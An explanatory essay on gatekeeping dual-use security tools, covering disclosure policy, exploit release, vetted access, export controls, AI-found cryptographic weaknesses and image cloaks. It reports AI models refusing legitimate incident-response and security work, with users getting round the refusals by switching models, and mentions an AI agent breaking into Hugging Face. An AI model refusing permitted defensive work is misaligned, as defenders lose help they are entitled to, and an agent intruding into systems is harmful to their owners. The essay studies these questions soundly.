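# Who should get access to defensive security tools that attackers can also use

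## How can a tool built for defence help an attacker?

Computer security depends on people who look for weaknesses before attackers find them. They use programs that scan networks for ways in, collections of known attacks and, increasingly, AI models that read code and report its flaws. Most of these tools would work equally well for an attacker. A dual-use tool is any tool, dataset, model or finding that helps people both to protect a system and to attack it. The gatekeeper is whoever decides who may have it, which could be the tool's maker, a company, a government or an independent body. Gatekeepers can err by giving attackers a tool that helps them or by denying defenders one they need.

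Defensive tools that attackers can also use take several forms. A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software, usually in enough detail for the software's maker to reproduce it. Attack software carries out a known attack automatically, so that a company can check whether its own systems are vulnerable to it. An image cloak, such as Glaze, makes small changes to a picture to keep AI models from learning from it correctly. Artists apply cloaks to their work before posting it online. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should block, and jailbreak datasets collect such inputs. Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and a red-team harness is software that runs many attacks against an AI model and scores the results. Some AI models with strong hacking skills, such as the one Anthropic gave to selected firms in Project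 Glasswing, can find flaws and write working attacks with little human help.

### Where defence and attack overlap

Some defensive tools give attackers the same information they give defenders. A vulnerability scanner checks every machine on a network for known weaknesses. The network's owner can use the results to make repairs, but an intruder can use them to break in. AI also helps both sides, though it may spread unevenly between them. Defenders in critical sectors need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standard methods exist for providing that assurance. Attackers can use any tool that already works without waiting for it.

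Defenders and attackers can also do the same thing with a tool. OpenAI offers vetted users fuller use of its models for security work. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, which may come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or from someone who plans to break into it. A model that refuses everything to do with hacking also refuses the programmer. For this reason, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects refusal by topic and proposes weighing each request along several dimensions of risk and benefit.

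A public fix can help attackers find a flaw before users receive the repaired version. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described one case in August 2026. A fix for a security flaw went up for public discussion, as is normal in open-source projects, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw (quoted in Willison, 2026). *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), OCaml's notice for what appears to be the same flaw, lists a private report on 11 August, a public fix on 14 August and a release on 20 August. Attackers could therefore study the fix for six days while ordinary users waited for the release. Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, so he could have exploited it well before the patch came out (reprinted in Schneier, *AIs Compress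 Exploit Timeline*, 2026).

The defender and the attacker may also work for the same institution. A company that builds image generators may train them on art scraped from the web and also employ researchers who test image cloaks. If one of those researchers asks a cloak's maker for its code, the request may be sincere, and artists may benefit from the answer. But whatever the researcher learns about defeating the cloak is also useful to the colleagues who assemble the training data. The gatekeeper can learn little from inspecting the tool or the request, and needs to know who pays the tester and where the results go.

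### What a gatekeeper can decide

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the tradeoffs at the two extremes of access to AI models that can hack. A fully closed model is harder to misuse, but it benefits only a small group of defenders, outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and access depends on the vendor's private decisions. A widely available model speeds up defenders' work but also makes it easier for attackers to experiment.

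A gatekeeper can choose what to release, to whom, when and on what conditions. For example, a researcher who has defeated a defence could release only the finding that it fails and roughly how badly. She could also add data such as the inputs on which it failed, then the code that produced those inputs, then a working tool that a stranger could use on a new target without understanding how it works. With each addition, an attacker needs less skill.

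Access to a defensive tool may be limited to its maker, extended to people who have passed vetting (a check on their identity, purpose and safeguards), or open to everyone. People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Access can also come with conditions, such as a log of every use. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) uses the researcher Shevlane's term *structured access* for offering a dangerous capability only through an interface whose owner can monitor, log and restrict what users do. Governments also set rules, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes those China has had since September 2021. Vendors must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, researchers may not publish details before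 a fix exists, and no one may share those details with organisations abroad other than the vendor.

The depth of access to a running system also matters. A tester with black-box access can use the system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect its code, parameters or internal workings, and so find weaknesses that might take an outsider a very long time to discover. A thief with white-box access can find weaknesses in the same way.

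Strict access conditions can block defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to help investigate. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, the model's safeguards blocked the work, and the staff used an open-weight model instead, one whose parameters anybody can download and run. Madhavapeddy similarly switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused his task. An attacker could have made either switch just as easily, so it is hard to see what the refusals prevented in these two cases.

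### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limit

The oldest rule in the field is that a defender should not rely on keeping the system itself secret. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. Under the second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher system must not require secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system." Under the third, users must be able to change their keys easily. An army can issue a new key if it loses one, but if its safety depends on a secret machine, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

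Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers, though people often apply it more broadly. Petitcolas points out that designers must treat a method as public while designing it, but need not make it public. The principle also doesn't oblige anyone to publish every working attack.

Many security researchers go further than Kerckhoffs and hold that hiding a design makes it less safe. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents the first formal model of one reason for this view. In the model, each hacker picks one system to search for flaws. Some hackers would report what they find, and the others would exploit or sell it. Examining a closed system carries a penalty *k*, which may stand for effort or legal risk, while examining an open one carries no penalty. A hacker's chance of being first is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone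 searching the same system. A hacker with motivation *z*, searching a system of value *V* with a chance *P* of being first, expects to gain *z* × *V* × *P*, minus *k* if the system is closed. Exploiting flaws generally pays much better than reporting them, so *z* tends to be higher among malicious hackers.

Suppose, for illustration, that both systems are worth 100, that the chance of being first is 10% in the open system and 20% in the less crowded closed one, and that *k* is 15. The open system then offers 10*z* and the closed one 20*z* − 15, so only hackers whose *z* exceeds 1.5 prefer the closed one. Malicious hackers are overrepresented in that group, so closing the system drives away a larger share of honest hackers than of malicious ones.

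Park and Park prove that this skew appears in every equilibrium in which anybody searches a closed system. They also prove that, with enough hackers, and provided the most strongly motivated are disproportionately malicious, attackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one. The number of hackers need not be large, since with an average of five searchers per system, the chance that nobody looks is already below 1%. The proof requires at least some honest hackers who can examine open systems for free, and it assumes that honest and malicious hackers have the same spread of skill. It also covers only the discovery of flaws, not what happens afterwards. It counts discovery by an honest hacker as a gain for security because somebody will then fix the flaw, so the result is much weaker where nobody can fix it. The theorem is about open systems and does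 not support publishing attacks on them.

Cal.com, a maker of open-source scheduling software, closed its code in April 2026, citing AI systems like Claude Mythos, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026). NHS England reportedly ordered the closure of several hundred code repositories in early May. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, object that it published no threat model and had no evidence that the closures hindered attackers. On 14 May, the UK's Government Digital Service and its science department advised departments, in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, to keep code open by default. The guidance says departments should close code only after writing down who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would realistically follow. It reasons that source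 code makes attackers modestly faster, an advantage that may grow with AI, but that they can also find flaws by probing the running service and may already hold copies of anything that was once public. This reasoning draws on user research, and the guidance offers no measured comparison of open and closed code, so it reflects a considered judgement but doesn't establish the size of the risk.

Kerckhoffs's principle also applies to testing, because a defence that has faced only ready-made attacks has not faced an enemy who knows the system. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) covers defences that try to hide whether particular data went into training, and scores attackers on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One defence cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but attackers who knew about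 the defence and changed their method got back to 0.653 and 0.694. This pattern is common. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes defences that looked robust against fixed attacks but broke repeatedly once attackers optimised against them, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the demand for adaptive testing back through work on image classifiers from 2018 and 2020. Some defences do hold. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), attackers with anything from black-box to white-box knowledge tried to subvert a language model's instructions across 30 scenarios, and none of them managed to authorise an action.

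The knowledge that makes a security test useful is also what an attacker wants, which puts gatekeepers in a difficult position. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that an attack needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to work across models, datasets and changes of tactic. Passing tests by a few friendly testers is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concedes that its automated attack could be misused but releases the method anyway, arguing that without capable public tests, developers will build defences that only appear robust. That argument is strong when developers can replace a broken defence, but weaker when they can't.

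### Four facts that should drive the decision

Secrecy does work in some settings. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered by leaves, which catches the first trespasser but not the second, who has heard about it and walks round. Secrecy does less for mass-market software because attackers can probe it repeatedly with little effort and tell each other what they learn. Swire's finished 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. It favours openness when only defenders gain, as in open-source software, and secrecy when only attackers gain, as in the army. Most dual-use tools help both, so the choice also depends on how soon attackers will have an equivalent anyway and whether anyone can repair the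 defence once its weakness is known.

A tool helps attackers only if it provides uplift, meaning that it lets them do more than they could with other tools they can get. A dangerous program that anyone can already download provides none. Uplift also shrinks as other tools catch up. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a US government test of how far models get in developing working attacks, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The gap is wide, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier, so withholding such a model probably delays attackers by months.

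How much a tool helps defenders depends on whether they can act on what it gives them. The maintainer of the open-source project rclone wrote on the discussion site Hacker News, in a comment Willison quotes, that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month. He said about three-quarters contained something that needed attention, and dealing with them took up a huge amount of his time. A vendor's fix also protects only the users who install it, and Mosk cautions that public records of fixes do not show whether users have done so.

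The OCaml flaw and a broken image cloak show that these facts can point to different conclusions. Details of the flaw gave attackers real help, which by itself would be a reason to withhold them. But attackers were probing within minutes of seeing the fix, and an AI agent could work out the flaw from a rumour, so secrecy offered little protection once anyone began to discuss the problem. Users could easily close the hole by installing the new version, so a gatekeeper could help most by shortening the six days between showing the fix and releasing it.

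Suppose a tester finds a way to strip an image cloak. The method might help a large AI company with its own experts only slightly, but help a hobbyist who wants to copy one illustrator's style considerably. Others might need a week or a year to find the same method. Repair works differently here than in the OCaml case. The cloak's maker can improve future versions, but cannot fix the copies of older pictures that scrapers already hold, and a ready-made removal tool would expose all of those at once. That is a reason to hold the tool back. But artists who do not hear of the finding will keep posting work under protection they no longer have. A gatekeeper could therefore publish the finding at once, give the code to the cloak's maker and vetted testers, and keep the finished tool from everyone else, though this protects the old pictures only until somebody else builds a similar tool.

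## What has security research learned about sharing flaws and attack software?

Security researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about what to do with the software flaws they find. They can keep a flaw secret, publish all the details immediately (full disclosure), or tell the maker first and publish later (coordinated disclosure). The best choice depends partly on factors researchers have since measured, such as how often attackers find the same flaw on their own and how quickly companies fix flaws that are publicly known.

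### Three policies for a newly found flaw

Secrecy makes the most sense when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examined 207 exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) from 2002 to 2016. The flaws they used stayed unknown to the public for almost seven years on average, and outsiders independently found only about 6% of them within a year. If those figures are typical, publishing a flaw often gives attackers knowledge they would otherwise have lacked for years.

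Ablon's exploits may not be typical, because they came from a private group that had kept them for its own use. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied over 4,300 publicly reported flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. Both estimates predate AI models that can search code for flaws, and these models probably make rediscovery faster.

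The best argument for full disclosure is that a company can ignore a flaw that only it and the finder know about. Once the flaw is public, customers can demand a fix, and in the meantime they can switch off the affected feature or look for signs of a break-in. Researchers at Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, spent over a decade reporting flaws privately and letting each maker choose when to publish. The team reported that many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). But with full disclosure, attackers can exploit the flaw at once, while users have to wait for a fix.

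Coordinated disclosure with a deadline gives a software maker time to repair a flaw and a reason to use that time. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao, 2008) models a coordinator who sets a protected period before publication and a maker who then decides when to release a fix. The maker pays for the fix but bears only part of the damage from attacks, so it tends to act later than would be best for everyone. The coordinator can correct this by shortening the period. In the model, a longer period does not always lead to a better fix, which weakens a common argument for giving makers more time. The deadline works only if the coordinator really will publish when a maker misses it.

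### One disclosure, day by day

On 10 September 2026, Google Project Zero reported a flaw in the software that Apple devices use to read image files. Its public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the dates of the report and the fix. The remaining dates follow from its *90+30 policy*, which gives makers 90 days to release a fix and then, normally, users 30 days to install it.

| Day | Date | Step |
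|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 September | Project Zero sends Apple a detailed technical description. The 90 days begin. |
| About 7 | About 17 September | Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw. It names Apple, the affected product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. |
| 46 | 26 October | Apple releases a fix. |
| 76 | 25 November | The 30 days for installing the fix end, and the technical details are due to become public. |
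| 90 | 9 December | The details would have become public on this day if Apple had released no fix. |

Apple could have asked for up to 14 more days if it had a fix almost ready on 9 December. Project Zero would then have published on day 120, no matter when in those 14 days the fix came out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker has only seven days to fix it, with a possible three more, though users still get 30 days to install a fix that arrives in time.

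Project Zero added the first-week announcement in July 2025. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often passes through several companies before it reaches anyone's device. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver, but phone makers must then add the repair to their own updates. With the announcement, those companies know to expect a fix. Willis argues that the announcement does not help attackers, because it contains nothing that would materially help them find the flaw. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but AI agents can now find flaws from rough hints, as the OCaml case showed. Naming the product narrows the search, especially when the product is a small library rather than an operating system.

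By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline, counting grace periods. Project Zero had extended the deadline beyond its normal rules for only ten flaws or groups of flaws. One was the pair of processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown, which got 216 days. The team also holds its own employer, Google, to the deadline. On 3 November 2026, its list showed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's Android or Pixel products.

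Google Project Zero argues that publishing these few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. An attack usually needs several flaws in sequence, and a report typically describes only one. Anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that flaw. This argument applies to reports that still need a lot of work to become attacks, not to ready-made attack software.

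### Does disclosure speed up fixes or attacks?

Disclosing flaws publicly seems to speed up fixes. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, with those of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers. For flaws not yet fixed, they estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a maker releasing a fix at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Open-source projects were faster than makers of closed-source software, and all makers responded faster to severe flaws. The researchers could not choose at random which flaws were disclosed early, so some of the difference may come from which flaws became public, but a second set of public data gave consistent results.

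How a fix affects attacks depends on whether the flaw was already public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a fix and public flaws with one. After allowing for the passage of time, they found that fixing an already public flaw reduced attacks, while fixing a secret flaw caused a burst of attacks that then died down. A fix for a secret flaw shows attackers where to look, as happened with OCaml.

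*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws they had disclosed in a more limited way. It found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers shifted their activity to earlier in a flaw's life. Full disclosure therefore does most harm to organisations that cannot repair their systems any sooner.

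Another way to limit disclosure is to buy flaws from the people who find them. Some security companies do this, then report the flaws privately to the makers and protect their own customers while a fix is on its way. Critics feared that details would leak through the buyers. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, examined two years of security alerts and found that flaws disclosed through these markets had a lower risk of exploitation and drew fewer attempts, and that attacks on them spread more slowly. Any leaks that may have occurred did not cancel out the benefit.

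Few flaws get a public exploit, but those that do tend to get one quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. The median time to publication was two days. The mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came much later, so policymakers who relied on the mean would badly overestimate how long defenders usually have.

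The strongest evidence for delaying exploit code comes from Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), which used the security company Kenna Security's records of over six billion instances of flaws on 13 million machines at almost 500 organisations. Cyentia produced the report with Kenna. When exploit code came out before a fix, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to repair these flaws, averaging 63 days against 53 for the others, although supporters of early release argue that it pushes defenders to act faster. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity.

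These figures do not prove that publication caused the extra attacks. Researchers and criminals may both prefer flaws that are easy to use and affect many machines, and those flaws would attract more attacks anyway. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, discussing related work by Cyentia, raises the possibility that public exploit code helps defenders recognise attacks, so more attacks are recorded. Neither explanation easily accounts for the slower repairs, though, and faster repair was supposed to be the main benefit of early release.

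The harm from secrecy is harder to see. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days without public notice. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times, and the danger spread from a small number of chosen victims to anyone who had not yet installed a fix.

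Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tried to measure whether attacks or fixes came first for 3,758 exploited flaws. Public records contained a dated fix for only 15.7% of them. Most of the attack dates were really the dates when someone added the flaw to a catalogue, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue took in a large backlog. After setting aside these and other unclear cases, they had 59 flaws where evidence of a fix came after evidence of an attack, by a median of 7.6 days. These cases are too few, and their dates too rough, to show how long exploited flaws usually go unfixed.

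The studies support telling makers about a flaw quickly, setting a deadline, and holding back working attack code until a fix exists. They provide less guidance on who else should learn of the flaw in the meantime.

### Giving vetted firms a head start

Security firms can protect people who have not yet installed a fix by programming antivirus software and network filters to recognise the attack. To do this, they need details of the flaw. If they get those details only when the fix comes out, attackers can start work at the same time. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, gives vetted firms the details early. Members must make protective products for Microsoft's customers and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they must not sell attack tools. Most members receive the details a day before the monthly fixes, and more closely vetted members receive them earlier.

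Google's Project Zero declines requests for similar early access to its reports, saying that in its experience such sharing leads to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent rules about whom to include. Microsoft's early-access programme has had at least one confirmed leak. On 13 March 2012 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that could crash computers without the fix appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data from his own private report in the code. In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, from the programme, saying it had broken its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft did not say publicly whether the firm had passed on the material deliberately.

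The evidence of a leak is much weaker for the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft released its first fixes on 8 July. Microsoft later said that attackers had tried to use the flaws as early as 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that Microsoft had notified members of the programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The timing made a leak plausible, and Microsoft investigated.

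Attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them some other way. The first fixes were incomplete, so later in July attackers could bypass them using what anyone could learn by studying them. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China, and the Chinese government denied involvement. Neither the timing nor the attribution shows that a member of the programme leaked anything. In August, Microsoft declined to say what its investigation had found.

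Microsoft nevertheless changed its terms that month. It said firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code. They would get a general written description instead, at the same time as the public fix. This limit depends on the law a firm must obey, so a firm with a clean record can lose access too. It reduces the damage a leak could do, but customers of the affected firms may have to wait longer for protection. Microsoft could make this change without proving who was responsible for the SharePoint attacks, and that proof might have taken years or never come.

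### Free attack software and vetted buyers

Metasploit and Cobalt Strike show what happens when people share a finished tool. The security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003. It is free, nobody vets its users, and it comes with a large collection of exploits that they can run without writing any code. A small company can use it to check whether a fix works, and makers of security products can study every exploit in it, but it also makes attacks easier for people with little skill.

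Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012, is a commercial product that professional red teams use to imitate what a patient intruder does after breaking in. A small program called Beacon runs on the compromised machine and receives commands from the tester's server. Its maker, now called Fortra, checks buyers' identities and intended uses before supplying a licence, and US export rules restrict sales to some countries. A licence has cost several thousand dollars a year per user, which also discourages casual buyers.

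Criminals got around these checks by taking leaked copies of the software, removing the part that verifies the licence and sharing the cracked versions. The security company Proofpoint reported in 2021 that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. In November 2022 Google described 34 cracked versions, the oldest dating from the product's first year. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with cracked copies to over 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Vetting each buyer could not prevent this, because any number of criminals can use a single leaked copy.

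On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, to disrupt servers and internet domains that criminals used with cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike software. The case relied partly on copyright, since the criminals were running the software without permission. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

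Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains and, on average, were getting servers taken down within one week of detection in the United States and two weeks elsewhere. Fortra has an interest in the result, and its figures measure copies of one product rather than attacks. Nobody has shown that ransomware attacks fell by a similar amount. Criminals could switch to Sliver, which is free, or to Brute Ratel, another product for vetted buyers that criminals had cracked by 2022.

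Selling to vetted buyers still helped after the leak. Paying customers usually run the latest version, so Google could write detection rules for the older, cracked versions without disrupting most legitimate tests. Fortra could also tell a court that particular copies were illegal. Metasploit's makers can't do the same, because anyone may run it. Licensing was much better at identifying and removing misuse than at preventing it, and it worked only because companies kept paying people to look for illegal servers.

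### How export controls caught ordinary disclosure

Governments have tried to control attack software too. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The controls covered products that create, deliver or command such software, and the technical knowledge for developing it.

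An ordinary exploit fits this definition, so a researcher who told a company in another country how to break into its product might be exporting controlled knowledge and need a licence. Because public information was exempt, the researcher could post the whole attack online without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the only company able to fix the flaw. In practice, the rules put coordinated disclosure at a disadvantage to full disclosure.

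The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of which warned about its effect on research and on the response to attacks. Companies operating in several countries had a particular problem because their own security staff might need licences to talk to one another. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because the rules were difficult to comply with. The contest bought flaws to report them to the phones' makers, so the controls had disrupted the kind of disclosure that makers wanted.

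The United States renegotiated with the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. The US rules that followed took effect in March 2022. They allow most exports of these tools for security work without an individual licence, but keep restrictions on many government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. This exception also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

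The original controls depended mainly on what the information described, which is nearly the same for an attacker and a defender, while the exemptions depend on who receives it and for what purpose. Correcting the controls took four years internationally and over eight in the United States, so a badly designed access rule can be slow to fix even when most of the people it affects agree on the problem.

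### Two AI discoveries, two decisions

In 2026 AI companies had to make similar decisions about flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving that a message is genuine. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

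The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of the scheme, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

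Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. It then published the full method, with working code, and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. There was little reason to hold anything back, because NIST publishes candidate schemes such as HAWK so that people will attack them, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real data. The designers could also deal with the problem by withdrawing the scheme, which they did the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September.

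Publication also let outsiders check the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run this kind of attack against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Other results are much harder to check. In the same post, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The model took a week to discover the attack, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident it was correct.

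Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography that people already relied on. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

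The main difference from HAWK is how long a repair takes. No single maker can release a fix for a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Banks, websites, governments and manufacturers have to replace the affected cryptography throughout their systems, and some devices may be difficult to update. NIST has already approved newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to them from several years away to the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would not put useful pressure on any single maker, and publishing the method when it expired would expose everyone who had not finished replacing the cryptography.

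Withholding the method made the warning harder to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which official messages seemed to conflict. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of the move to newer cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The companies issued their statement three days later, partly to calm people down.

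Outside researchers cannot test the December findings as they could the attack on HAWK. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But governments are not neutral. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks other countries' codes, so telling the US government first gave early warning to an institution that could use the weaknesses as well as defend against them. The joint statement does not address that conflict, but a company could hardly avoid it, because the move to new cryptography depends on the same government's standards and warnings.

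The companies' secrecy is also unlikely to last indefinitely. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, and Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States do such research too. The announcement also helps a determined rival a little by confirming that there is something to find. The companies have given a date for their own systems, but many other organisations will need longer, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rival will find the same weaknesses first.

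## Should the code of image cloaks be kept from outside testers?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of an attack, whereas the makers of Glaze, one of the most widely used image cloaks, withhold the source code of a defence. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the program and apply it to a picture, but the team keeps the code private to make the cloak harder to defeat. Outside researchers have still defeated Glaze more than once, and their tests give some idea of what the secrecy achieved.

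### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from vast numbers of pictures collected from the web. Someone can copy a particular illustrator by fine-tuning a finished generator, which means training it further on a few of that illustrator's pictures. The generator can then draw any subject in something close to the illustrator's style. The Glaze Project, a University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao, calls this style mimicry. It reports that copied artists lose commissions and that poor imitations damage their reputations.

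Glaze interferes with how an image generator reads pictures. The generator's encoder converts each picture into a compact set of numbers that the generator learns from. Glaze changes the picture slightly, so that it looks almost the same to a person but its numbers resemble those of a picture in another style. In the project's example, a generator might interpret a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

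Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, a critical test of Glaze and two other cloaks. Glaze ranks 50 preset styles by their distance from the artist's own and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A closer style would protect too little, and a more distant one would leave too many visible marks, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). Glaze then makes a hidden copy of the picture in the chosen style and looks for small changes that bring the encoding of the original close to that of the copy. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, write the task as:

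minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖, subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p

Here *x* is the picture, *δ* the changes, *E* the encoder and Ω(*x*, *T*) the hidden copy in target style *T*. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, and *p* is the largest difference the artist will accept, which is 0.07 in the published set-up. A larger *p* gives stronger protection but makes the changes easier to see.

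The Glaze team claims that taking a screenshot of a cloaked image, cropping it, compressing it or adding noise does not remove the protection. The team also warns that Glaze is not a permanent solution, because a future algorithm could expose art it once protected, and that it does less for styles generators can already reproduce well, such as impressionism. The team hopes Glaze will protect artists while they wait for laws and regulation.

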